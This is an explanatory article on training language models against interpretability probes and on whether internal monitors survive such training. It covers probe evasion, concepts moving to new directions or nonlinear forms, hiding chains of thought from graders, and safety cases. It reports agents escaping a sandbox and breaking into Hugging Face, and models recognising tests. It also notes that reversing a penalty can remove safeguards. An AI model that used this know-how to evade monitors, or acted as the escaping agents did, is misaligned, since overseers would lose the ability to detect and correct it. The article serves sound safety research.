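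| Level | Monitor | What it means if this monitor works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same direction at the same layer | The developer can keep using the original monitor |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer | The concept is still readable along some direction |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | The layer still carries the information, possibly in a form no linear probe can read |
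| 4 | A probe at another layer | The model represents the concept elsewhere |
| 5 | A separate model reading the input or output | An outside reader can detect the concept, whether or not the edited model represents it |

The researchers mostly report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen example with the concept scores higher than one without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. They measure it on examples not used to fit the probe. This is especially important at level 3, because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples.

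Levels 2 to 4 need fresh labels. If the behaviour is hard to recognise from the text, the developer may have no reliable examples for refitting the probe. In that case, only the original monitor is practical.

### When the concept moves to a new direction

If the original monitor fails but a refitted linear probe works, the model probably now represents the concept along a different direction. This happened with the background in the bird test when the penalised direction stayed fixed.

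A simple linear model helps explain why this can begin immediately. Suppose a model has relied on a concept and the developer removes the direction that carried it. With squared error, and a concept independent of the other inputs, the first training step afterwards restores this fraction of the lost reliance:

fraction restored = η × (length of the readout's remaining weights)²

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a length of 1, a tenth returns in one step, however precisely the developer removed the old direction. The new representation grows along a direction that the readout already uses for legitimate information. This pressure disappears if the task error isn't correlated with the concept.

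The result therefore depends on how often the developer re-estimates the penalised direction. When Fel and colleagues re-estimated it every 50 steps in the bird test, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When they did so every 5,000 steps, the model's reliance on the background grew again between updates.

The timing of the check also matters. In the linear model, task performance can recover before the old reliance on the unwanted feature returns. When the legitimate features explain 90% of the variation in the unwanted one, the model at one point has regained about 98% of the lost performance but only 53% of the old reliance. Further training restores the rest. A developer who tests an early checkpoint and then continues training may therefore release a model that depends on the unwanted feature much more than the tested checkpoint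 did.

On sycophancy, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931 during penalised training, so it ranked 6.9% of pairs in the wrong order, up from 1.9%. A refitted linear probe still scored perfectly, but it could have learned the wording of the replies instead of a general sign of giving in. The 96 pairs of replies in the test were built from ten fixed templates, such as "I stand corrected", and the same templates appeared in the data used to fit the probe.

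The change was larger on Countdown when gradients passed through the probe. The original monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions, fell from 0.98 to 0.57 after 150 updates. A refitted probe reached 0.97–0.98. These tests used actions recorded from the model before training, so they do not show that either probe would recognise a new kind of cheating from the trained model.

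A developer who checks for drift by measuring only the angle between the old and new concept directions can be misled. Suppose the concept originally shifts the activations by (2, 0), and the monitor's output is the first value. If the shift becomes (2, 2), the direction has turned by 45 degrees, but the output still shifts by 2, so the monitor works as before if the noise is unchanged. If the shift becomes (0.2, 0.2), the angle is the same, but the output shifts by only a tenth of the original amount.

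Fel and colleagues observed this difference in Mistral. With the frozen reward, the harmfulness direction turned by about 50 degrees, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84.

### Keeping gradients out of the monitor

The harmfulness test gives the clearest evidence of why the original monitor fails. Fel and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 harmful and safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset. Its AUROC was 0.87 before training. When gradients passed through the probe, the monitor's AUROC fell to 0.58–0.64 within 50 updates, whether they kept the training probe fixed or refitted it after every update. A new linear probe still reached 0.84–0.86.

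When the same probe supplied only a reward, with no gradient passing through its score, the original monitor stayed at 0.84–0.86. Adding the direct probe penalty to training that used a frozen copy lowered the original monitor from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. The direct gradient therefore seems responsible for much of the damage, although each result comes from one run.

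These figures support the claim in the title of *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* only if the developer is willing to refit the monitor. The paper also compared a single linear probe with a more elaborate detector called a polytope. Before training, the two separated harmful from benign activations about equally well, but the nonlinear version of the polytope gave a better training signal. Initial accuracy is therefore not enough to choose a detector for training. Other researchers have also reported that models can learn to evade the probes used to train them.

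Moving an old monitor to another layer didn't solve the problem. The penalty acted at layer 19, but the original probes became less accurate from about layer 6 upwards, because the gradient had passed through all the layers below the penalty. New linear probes worked across the layers. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02–0.04 higher than these, and the gap was similar in a model trained without a harmfulness penalty, so the concept had probably not moved into a nonlinear form.

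After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30, meaning it now tended to score harmful answers lower than safe ones. A developer who watched only the average score from such a monitor could mistakenly take it as evidence of a safer model.

With a frozen copy, the original monitor still worked after longer training, but the models' behaviour got worse. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.85–0.86, and harmfulness was 0.01. However, Mistral answered only 40% of safe prompts and Llama only 58%, and their replies to harmful prompts had grown to the maximum length.

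RLFR also used a frozen copy, and its reward probes kept working on the trained model. When Prasad and colleagues used the probes to choose among candidate repairs, the success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read activations from the original model or the trained one. The developer can therefore run the trained model without also hosting the original.

The comparison comes from a single run, and it tests only whether the probes rank the candidates usefully. The probes' estimates of how likely a repair is to succeed could have become less accurate without changing the ranking. In a blog post, Prasad and colleagues call the result "only a first data point".

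The model was never trained against the separate probe that detects false claims. That probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in the original validation. When it was used on the trained model, 85% of the claims it flagged were false, but it caught only 56% of all false claims. These results don't isolate the effect of training, because the second test also relied on another probe to find where each claim began and ended. They do show why a developer should test the complete monitoring system on text the trained model writes.

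### When the concept disappears from the layer

If the original direction, a new linear probe and a new nonlinear probe all fail to detect a concept at the same layer, the model may have stopped representing it there. This happened in the bird test when Fel and colleagues applied some penalties at the last layer.

With the gradient penalty, the average activations for the four combinations of bird and background remained separate, so the model could still represent the background even though it had stopped using it. With gradient × input, the land and water averages for each kind of bird merged, because the encoder had shrunk the activation along the concept direction.

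Blocking the gradient through the activation removes this direct route and keeps the background readable. When the researchers let part of the gradient through, the original monitor kept working until the gradient reached a critical strength, then failed abruptly. This critical strength was lower when the penalty was larger, so a monitor that works under a weak penalty may fail under a slightly stronger one.

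At the last layer, the penalties that gave the highest worst-group accuracy also stopped the monitor from working. Selecting a model by accuracy alone would therefore have favoured erasing the concept being monitored. That may be acceptable when the concept is the background of a bird picture, but not when it is harmfulness, because a model must recognise harmful requests to refuse them.

When a probe fails to find information, this is evidence only that the information can't be extracted by the kinds of computation the probe can do. At the last layer of the bird classifier, this evidence of erasure is fairly strong, because the nonlinear probe was more powerful than the readout that followed it. In the middle of a network, later layers may extract information that a small probe misses, so the developer should test other layers and repeat the input swaps.

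### When the concept remains in a nonlinear form

A concept can disappear from every linear probe while the layer still contains it. Suppose the concept c is either +1 or −1, and a is another value that is randomly +1 or −1. The layer stores

z₁ = a

z₂ = a × c

The four equally likely cases are:

| a | c | z₁ | z₂ | z₁ × z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
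| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

c can't be predicted from z₁ or z₂ alone, since each is +1 half of the time for either value of c. The average activations are (0, 0) for both values, so the difference of means is zero. Any weighted sum of z₁ and z₂ has an AUROC of 0.5. But the product z₁ × z₂ always equals c, because a × a is 1.

A later layer can recover the concept with ordinary network operations. For these values,

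½ × (|z₁ + z₂| − |z₁ − z₂|) = c

A ReLU is a common type of neuron that replaces negative inputs with zero. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, so four are enough to turn the product back into a concept that a linear probe can read.

Fel and colleagues found a real case of this at layer 9 of the bird model. They used LEACE, an erasure method that makes the average activation the same with and without the concept. Afterwards, the original linear direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Linear probes worked again within two layers. The erasure had removed the difference between the averages but left a difference in how the activations varied together.

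Reliance penalties at the same layer did not cause this. They kept the original direction at 0.98 or above.

Frequently refitting the linear direction being removed can encourage a network to represent the concept nonlinearly. In a small artificial network, the researchers repeatedly found the concept's current linear direction and removed it. The network had time to rebuild a linear representation when removals were at least 20 steps apart, but it developed a nonlinear one when they were ten steps or fewer apart. In the nonlinear case, a linear probe explained at most 1.4% of the variation in the concept, while a nonlinear probe explained 99%.

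These step counts are not a general guide. In another version of the experiment, with five runs, removing the direction every 20 steps was enough to produce the nonlinear form. Updates every 50 steps had also helped in the bird test. A developer therefore has to find a suitable interval for each model and check for both kinds of representation.

The most informative test in the artificial network was to fit a new linear direction, remove it, and measure task accuracy immediately. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the concept and 65.2% without it. After frequent refitting, the network still scored 80% when the new direction was removed, so it was using the concept in a form the removal didn't affect. After infrequent refitting, accuracy fell to about 50% because the new linear representation shared a direction with legitimate features, and removing it damaged both.

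Applying this test to a real model requires an estimate of how well the model could do without the concept. A balanced dataset can provide that estimate for bird pictures, but the right figure may be unknown for a trait such as deception.

The network also has to be able to use the information that remains. When the researchers left only a linear readout after the point where they removed the concept, a nonlinear probe could still recover most of it, but the network's accuracy fell to 50%. A successful nonlinear probe shows that the information is present, and the accuracy test and input swaps show whether the model uses it.

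A network could also store a concept in the product of three activations, or spread it across layers and token positions. A probe that looks only for products of two activations would miss both.

### From a symptom to the next check

Different causes can produce the same symptom, so the table gives the most likely cause of each symptom and a test that could confirm it or rule it out.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
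|---|---|---|
| The penalty falls but the behaviour stays the same | The activations have moved away from what the probe detects | Refit the probe and compare the lengths of the activations with those before training |
| Behaviour improves on familiar prompts only | The model has learned a narrow response | Change the opening words, the context and the task |
| The target behaviour falls and refusals of safe requests rise | The penalty also suppresses harmless behaviour, or training has gone on too long | Compare weaker penalties and earlier checkpoints on new safe prompts |
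| Some training runs work and others fail | The outcome depends on the random seed | Run more seeds and report the share that fail |
| The original monitor fails but a new linear probe works | The concept has moved to a new direction | Test the new probe on text from the trained model |
| Linear probes fail but a nonlinear probe works | The concept remains in a nonlinear form | Probe later layers and measure accuracy after a new linear removal |
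| All probes at one layer fail and swaps have no effect | The model has probably erased the concept at that layer | Probe earlier and later layers, and check whether the model needs the concept elsewhere |
| All probes at one layer fail but swaps still change the answer | The concept is in a form or place that the probes do not cover | Try other layers, token positions and kinds of probe |
| The original monitor works but the answers are poor | The model has learned to write text that scores well | Read samples and grade them with an independent judge |

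## Whether safety can rest on edits of this kind

An edited model can pass several of these checks and still have a fault. Those checks use the model's activations, as the edit did, and training may have rearranged the activations so that tools of this kind no longer detect the fault.

This hardly matters for the bird classifier, because a person can look at the pictures and count the mistakes. Deception is harder to check. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that behaviour is unreliable evidence about deceit, and compares relying on it to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. A developer who worries about deception therefore wants evidence from inside the model, but training on that evidence could make it unreliable too.

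### The case against training on interpretability

Machine-learning researchers keep a test set of examples that the model never trains on. Amodei wants interpretability to serve as a similar test of alignment, that is, of whether a model has the aims its developers intended. Training may reward a model for merely appearing aligned, so the check should use tools that were not used in training. He advises developers to be very hesitant to train production models on features or circuits.

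In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned this caution into a prohibition. His rule, as quoted in Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), is to train on a model's final output, but never on the method that produced it or on the technique that analyses the method. He argues that training on the technique teaches the model to defeat it.

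The argument has four steps:

1. Behaviour alone cannot rule out a concealed fault, so the developer needs an internal test.
2. Training on the test's signal favours any change that makes the model pass, including changes that hide the fault from the test.
3. A pass is therefore weaker evidence after such training than before it.
4. The lost evidence can matter more than the improvement in behaviour, so the training can make the developer less safe.

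Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments support the second and third steps when gradients pass through the probe, since the original monitor then fell close to chance. Whether the fourth step holds depends on two quantities:

faulty models that pass = models with the fault × share of them that the test misses

Suppose that 10 of every 100 training runs produce a model with a hidden fault, and a test catches nine of the ten, so one faulty model passes. The developer then trains on the test's signal. Now only five runs in 100 produce the fault, but the test catches just one of the five, so four faulty models pass. Four times as many faulty models get through as before, even though training halved the number produced. Because the share of faulty models that the test misses rose from 10% to 80%, training would have had to cut the number of faulty models at least eightfold to keep the number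 that pass from rising.

The developer has also lost warnings. Before the change, the test raised nine justified alarms, each of which could have led to the cause of the fault, but afterwards it raised only one.

A test can become less reliable even if it is never used as a training signal. Suppose a training procedure always produces the fault, the test misses it one time in ten, and the developer reruns training with a new random seed until a model passes. The chance that a faulty model passes within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Amodei therefore also warns against using the diagnostic test too many times to adjust one production run, although he expects this to leak information much more slowly than training on the test directly. Using a monitor's readings to choose the strength of a penalty weakens the monitor in the same way.

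The objection is therefore strongest when gradients pass through a probe for deception. It is much weaker when a developer uses a probe once to remove mislabelled pairs from a dataset, because the model then gets no repeated feedback from the probe. It is also weaker for concepts that are visible in the output, such as bold text, because the developer can still see them if the probe stops working.

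Internal monitors are already in use, which weakens another possible objection, that no test worth protecting exists yet. At OpenAI, classifiers read a model's activations at every token it writes and pass possible problems to automated investigators, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). These monitors are simpler than the tools Amodei had in mind in 2025, when he expected interpretability to need five to ten years to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced models.

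To test its expanded monitoring, OpenAI replayed the records of the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In the replay, the monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay tested the whole system, so it does not show how much the activation probes contributed. Still, a developer who trained on such probes would put a working safeguard at risk.

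### Training with one tool and testing with another

Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, accepts that this tension is real. In Goodfire's essay on intentional design, he suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. Training tools must use little compute because they run at every step, while a test before release can take far longer. He would use sparse autoencoders and similar decompositions during training. For testing, he would keep activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, and AI agents with plenty of time to investigate.

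The protection from using two tools depends on how often they miss the same faults. If each tool misses 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, the second tool adds nothing. This overlap matters more when the first tool is used in training, because the faults that survive training are the ones it misses. The developer needs to know how often the second tool catches those faults.

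McGrath points out that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how much the tools can differ from one another. In Fel and colleagues' artificial network, where only a nonlinear probe could still read the concept, a second linear tool would have given the same false reassurance as the first. This supports McGrath's preference for more flexible tools at the testing stage.

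Flexible tools can also go wrong when they use one model, an oracle, to describe another's internals. Fel and colleagues note that the oracle's report can reflect its own knowledge instead of the other model's. An oracle asked whether a model knows that a file is forbidden might infer the likely answer from the question. To check for this, a developer could ask the oracle about facts planted in the tested model that it has no other way to know.

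The second tool also has to stay separate from training. If it finds a fault and the developer retrains the model until the tool no longer detects it, that tool has influenced training too, and a trustworthy final check needs a third. McGrath describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before use in a frontier training run.

### Frozen readers and Byrnes's defence

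Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model removes the most direct way to evade it. McGrath reports that this approach kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning on hallucinations. That is encouraging, but a web search can expose a hallucination, so the result is only weak evidence that the approach would work on deception that no such check can expose.

Byrnes defends such training on more theoretical grounds, though he agrees with Mowshowitz that the straightforward version is almost definitely a very bad idea for language models unless interpretability someday becomes thorough enough to catch every problematic thought. He thinks the human brain does something similar without the same failure. A person feels bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, even though nothing painful reaches the senses, so some part of the brain must read the belief that the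 friend is suffering and turn it into a reward signal.

In Byrnes's account, this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when predictions turn out wrong and desires in response to rewards. The reward for compassion therefore cannot directly change the belief that triggers it. A person who found the friend's suffering unpleasant to think about would not, through this route, come to believe that the friend was well.

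A language model does not have separate parameters for what it represents and what it tends to do. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggests using gradient routing to separate them, so that rewards from interpretability update only the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter adds that such parameters may not exist, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable.

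About a week after publishing, Byrnes corrected his claim. Suppose a system can deceive either in a way that triggers an alarm or in a way that doesn't. Nothing in his design would create the second method, but if it arose by chance, it would earn more reward than the first and become more common. Partial steps towards it could also earn some reward. The same applies to a frozen probe, since training can still find texts that the probe misreads.

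Byrnes concludes only that the brain-like version is not obviously doomed and is worth studying, which is weak support for current methods. A commenter on *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* likewise expects a sound theory of such training to look quite different from Goodfire's work.

### Why refitting depends on labels

Of the replies to the objection, refitting the monitor after training has the most experimental support, but it requires correctly labeled examples. On Countdown, a program could label the answers, because opening the forbidden file leaves a record. For concealed deception, the old monitor cannot supply the labels, because its reliability is in question, and people who read the answers may be fooled.

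Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them deceptive. Reviewers recognise 60 of these and label the other 40 as honest. A probe trained on their labels learns to separate the 60 from all the other answers, including the 40 that the reviewers missed. If it does this perfectly, it will score an AUROC of 1.0 when tested against the same reviewers' labels, even though it misses 40% of the deceptive answers.

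Developers can produce labels in other ways, for example by telling a model to lie or by training a deceptive habit into a copy. They then have to assume that these lies look the same inside the model as lies that arise during ordinary training. Wong and colleagues' biography experiment is a reason for caution about this assumption. Their probe's detection rate was more than twice as high for hallucinations in its training data as for those that reinforcement learning later produced.

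Records that the model cannot alter are a better source of labels. OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of its agents' actions in write-once storage, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If an agent claims to have run a test that does not appear in the transcript, the developer can correctly label the claim false without relying on a monitor. This works for claims about actions, but not for a model's aims.

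*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes that developers keep the version of a model from before they trained it with interpretability tools. They would run their evaluations on the old version, trust the new version no more than the old, and make both equally available. This would preserve a model whose internals have not adapted to the tools, but it would not reveal faults that appeared during the later training.

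### The same rule for chains of thought

Developers already apply a version of Mowshowitz's rule to the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Monitors search this text for signs of cheating. OpenAI recommends hiding it from the automated graders that set rewards, in guidelines published on 29 September 2026, The Indian Express reports. A grader that punished any mention of cheating could teach the model to cheat without mentioning it, so the grader judges only the answer and the actions.

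This separation is hard to maintain in practice. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the chains of thought during some of the training of recent models. Anthropic had made the same mistake in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which Redwood Research published. OpenAI found no clear damage to monitoring, and the review mostly agrees, so some exposure does not necessarily ruin a monitor. However, these graders were not set up to punish suspicious reasoning, whereas a penalty from a deception probe acts directly on the monitored property.

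Training on activations has some advantage over training on written reasoning. A model can carry out a plan without mentioning it in its text, but it still has to compute the plan, so the information must remain somewhere in its activations or its text. A refitted probe therefore has something to find, though it may be in a form that nobody knows how to read. A chain of thought that no longer mentions the plan gives a new reader much less to find.

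The comparison also gives a reason for more caution. Booth's November 2026 TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reports that models increasingly do their work without writing it down. If chains of thought become less informative, developers will depend more on internal monitors, and damaging those monitors will do more harm.

### From 32 billion parameters to frontier models

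Booth writes that Goodfire has tested its technique only on models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was used to test the sycophancy penalty, while the reinforcement-learning experiments on Countdown and hallucinations used models with 9 and 12 billion. Reinforcement learning gives a model the most opportunity to find outputs that a probe scores incorrectly, so the most important risk has been tested only on the smaller models.

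Fel expects edits of this kind to work better in larger models. He told Booth that a larger model should have a "cleaner" representation of each concept, and Fel and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models' representations of abstract concepts are easier to read and apply across more contexts. A cleaner direction would make a penalty more selective and a refitted monitor more accurate.

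Other effects of scale would make evasion easier. A larger network has more ways to represent the same concept, and frontier developers train for much longer than 150 or 400 updates. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of escaping a monitor may appear in larger models. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

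Both effects could be real, because a concept may be easy to read before training and easy to move during it. To find out which matters more, researchers would have to apply the same edit to models of increasing size, keep the training pressure comparable, and measure how the behaviour and the original monitor change. A trend across four or five sizes would support a forecast for the next one, though a new ability could still break the trend.

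Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the method "could be a breakthrough", but that its use will depend partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of finding and interpreting a model's internal patterns.

### Who chooses the concepts

An edit that works lets someone decide which concepts a model may express or rely on. At present, the company that trains the model usually decides. Goodfire imagines a language model making the decision for each training example using a written constitution, but someone would still have to write the constitution. Booth observes that even a perfectly controllable AI would leave open who should control it.

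Many of these choices cannot be settled on technical grounds. A model that screens job applications should ignore an applicant's sex, but a model that advises on medicine doses may need to consider a patient's. Even reducing sycophancy requires someone to decide how firmly a model should hold its view when a user disagrees about politics or religion rather than arithmetic. A harmfulness direction also reflects the judgement of whoever labelled the examples used to find it, and a developer who penalises that direction applies that judgement to every conversation.

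Developers already shape a model's values when they select data and write instructions for graders. An internal edit can be harder for outsiders to notice because the training data may contain no sign of it. Someone who read all of OLMo 3's preference data would not learn that it taught sycophancy or that a penalty had removed the sycophancy. Outsiders could better criticize such edits if the developer published the list of concepts, the examples that define each one and the strength of each penalty.

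Some suppressed concepts would also be evidence about the model's welfare. Amodei writes that interpretability would be crucial here because nobody could trust an AI system's own reports about its welfare, since training might have taught it to pretend to be fine. A developer who trained away internal signs of distress to make a model more pleasant would remove that evidence too.

OpenAI's guidelines give some idea of who would review such decisions. They recommend that several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, examine the safety argument for a training run and that each have the right to veto it, as IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This spreads responsibility, but all the reviewers work for the company.

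### Turning the control against safeguards

The methods work the same way whether or not the concept is harmful. Changing the sign of λ in a reward turns a penalty on harmful content into a bonus, and a developer can subtract a refusal direction as easily as add one.

Misuse of these edits adds little to the existing danger from models whose weights are public, because, as Amodei notes, people can already strip away their guardrails. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, the people who could misuse such an edit are insiders and anyone who steals the weights. Better maps of the model's concepts would let them work faster and do less of the damage to its other abilities that might otherwise reveal the tampering.

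A developer could also weaken a safeguard by accident. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and blocking further steps when a measure of this passes a set threshold. Suppose a model keeps exceeding the threshold, so its developer trains it against a probe for test recognition. The reading falls and the model passes. It may have stopped recognising tests, or it may still recognise them in a form that the probe does not detect. In the second case, the threshold no longer works as a safeguard, and the model's good behaviour in later tests may not continue after release.

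### What a safety case would have to show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" for AI and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

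Monitoring would be central to such a safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, during training and before deployment. According to InfoCom, the company has also proposed that the requirements for passing a first shared capability limit focus on monitoring. An edit that improves behaviour but damages a monitor could therefore weaken the safety case.

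A case that cites an internal edit would need evidence for at least these claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour changed | Tests on new cases, with input swaps and several training runs | The main evidence is the training penalty or the probe that supplied it |
| An independent test still works | A different kind of tool finds known faults in models that had the same edit | Both tools share a blind spot, or the developer used the test to choose settings |
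| The labels are right | Records or planted facts that do not depend on the model's own account | Reviewers could label only the obvious cases |
| The result applies to this model | Tests on the model itself, and a trend across smaller ones | The case relies on one small model |
| The edit has lasted | The same tests after the final stage of training | Training continued after the last test |
| Other safeguards still work | Separate tests of refusals and of every monitor that reads the edited layers | The developer tested only the edited behaviour |

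The second claim is the hardest to support. To test it for a safety case, a developer could plant a hidden fault in copies of the model, apply the same edit to them, and ask a separate team to find the fault. Anthropic has tried this without the edit. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

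Even if the test finds the fault in 20 copies out of 20, its true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of such faults, the developer would need 299 successes in a row, each with its own training run, which is out of reach for a frontier model. The planted faults would also have to resemble the ones that arise on their own. Anthropic's safety-case sketches from 2024 cover the situation where developers cannot rule out that a model could undermine monitoring or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. A planted habit of exploiting loopholes would be a poor substitute for those behaviors.

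Outside assessors could check some of these claims. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it finds. It could gather evidence at a larger scale than in its own experiments. But Goodfire also sells the tools, so a developer should not rely on it alone to judge whether training with them is safe.

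Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's assignment includes checking whether monitors would detect reasoning behind an attempt to work against the developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees.

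Because no single piece of this evidence will be conclusive, a safety case also has to cover what happens if the edit fails. OpenAI describes its protections as layers: if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. During training, it relies heavily on sandboxes because it cannot yet be sure of a model's alignment. An internal edit can be one of these layers if the others do not depend on it. For example, a sandbox without internet access still confines a model if its edit fails. A deception monitor that relies on the same direction as the edit may fail at the same time, so it should not count as a second layer.

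## What would change for the people who build models

These methods require someone who can find a concept direction, change the training code and run the checks afterwards. Goodfire wants to sell much of that skill as software, and released its product, Silico, on 30 April 2026. A few months earlier, the company had announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had a $150 million funding round at a $1.25 billion valuation.

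### What Silico does

Goodfire describes Silico as a set of interpretability techniques, a workspace for training and debugging models, and an agent that plans and runs experiments. For example, a user might ask why a classifier fails on certain patients. The agent then proposes features or neurons that could be responsible, tests each idea, tries to disprove it, and returns results that the user can trace back to the code.

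Silico can look for the features behind a single prediction, or run a general health check for problems such as undertraining. In a finished model, the user can alter chosen neurons, as in Goodfire's trolley-problem example. Before the next training run, the user can change the data, the objective or the architecture based on what the agent found. This is still the ordinary cycle of training and retraining, but with a better diagnosis between runs.

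Both uses require the model's weights. A hospital can use Silico on a classifier it trained, and a company can use it on an open-weight language model it fine-tunes, but not on a closed model it rents over the internet. Silico's own agents run on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Silico's users could not examine in this way.

Goodfire at first set prices case by case, but by August 2026 it offered a subscription for $1,000 a month. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, discussed it in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. The subscription buys credits for roughly five to ten autonomous experiments a week, which works out to about $23 to $46 each. Users can also spend the credits on computing time, or connect their own machines and pay Goodfire nothing for computing. A newsletter from The Cognitive Revolution gives the price as $1,000 per seat for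 enterprise customers, and says that Goodfire's hands-on research contracts can easily reach seven figures. Verdantix, an analyst firm, lists a macOS download for individual researchers and an enterprise version for a team's own infrastructure.

Published studies support several of the underlying techniques, but the examples given for Silico are mostly anecdotes. The interviewer mentioned a user whose reinforcement-learning run had collapsed, so the model kept producing the same first token. Editing the weights reportedly restored variety without a new run. Balsam said that users rate Silico's research judgement above that of other tools, and that he hopes to find a way to measure the difference. Goodfire also claims in *Understand and debug your AI model* that feedback from a diffusion model's own internals produced about 30% more viable candidate materials.

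Language models consistently say yes when asked whether a person who has had four drinks should drive home because everyone else has had eight. A Goodfire researcher traced this to a neuron whose activation rose with the number of drinks, but not steeply enough. Strengthening the neuron, a form of steering, corrected the answer, reportedly with no other effects. Balsam nevertheless calls steering "cheating" as a solution. It can prove that a neuron matters, but he wants training to produce a model in which the neuron responds correctly from the start.

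### From retraining to correction during training

Tom McGrath's essay for Goodfire describes this aim in terms of control theory. An open-loop system acts without measuring the result, like a heater on a timer, while a closed-loop system measures the result and adjusts, like a heater with a thermostat. McGrath thinks training is usually closer to open-loop.

Gradient descent measures the loss and corrects the parameters at every step, but the loss doesn't measure most of what a developer cares about. In the essay scorer with two weights, the loss fell to zero while the model learned to rely on style, and nothing in training measured that reliance. McGrath wants to measure such side effects while the model is still learning them. The need is greater in reinforcement learning, where the developer cannot read the training examples in advance.

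He also wants models to learn from written feedback. A label for which of two answers is better carries at most one bit of information, and a reward is a single number. A user who writes "I wish you would stop talking like a pirate" identifies the fault and implies that the mathematics was acceptable. A compiler's error message can be just as specific. Conventional training reduces such feedback to a score, and the gradient of that score changes everything that affected the answer.

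McGrath would instead use the complaint to identify the part of the update that involves the pirate features and discard it. The training algorithm could also reverse that part, so that examples of pirate speech taught the model not to talk like a pirate. This would happen separately for each training example and would need no extra data.

Researchers can already split an update into labelled features and match a complaint to the labels, though the labels can be misleading. Methods for discarding only the chosen part of an update are less developed, because deleting part of the gradient fails. McGrath says other algorithms allow selective learning, and names preventative steering, concept ablation and gradient routing among Goodfire's influences. Persona vectors are the closest to a method that uses written feedback, because they start from an instruction that names the trait. The developer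 still has to test the resulting vector before training with it.

McGrath acknowledges that Goodfire's techniques, which can shape relatively simple behaviours and rewire small circuits, cannot yet specify complex behaviours. McGrath also notes that long reinforcement-learning episodes pose further problems because they contain a great deal of information to interpret and because gradients cannot pass through the random choice of each token.

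### One fault, two development cycles

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to teach mathematics, using transcripts of cheerful human tutors. The finished model praises wrong answers.

In the usual cycle, the company discovers the problem during evaluation. It guesses that some transcripts contain too much praise, rewrites or removes them, trains again from the original model and repeats the evaluation. Each wrong guess requires another training run.

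The table compares this with McGrath's proposed cycle. Companies already do everything in the second column, so the last column refers to the internal method.

| Stage | Usual cycle | With internal tools | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Read a sample of the transcripts | Predict from the model's features what the transcripts will teach | Demonstrated on preference data |
| Stating the aim | Write instructions for the people preparing the data | Turn a written complaint into a tested direction | Partly demonstrated |
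| Training | Train on every transcript in full | Supply, remove or penalise the trait during training | Partly demonstrated |
| During the run | Watch the loss and a few test scores | Measure the trait and adjust the intervention automatically | Partly demonstrated |
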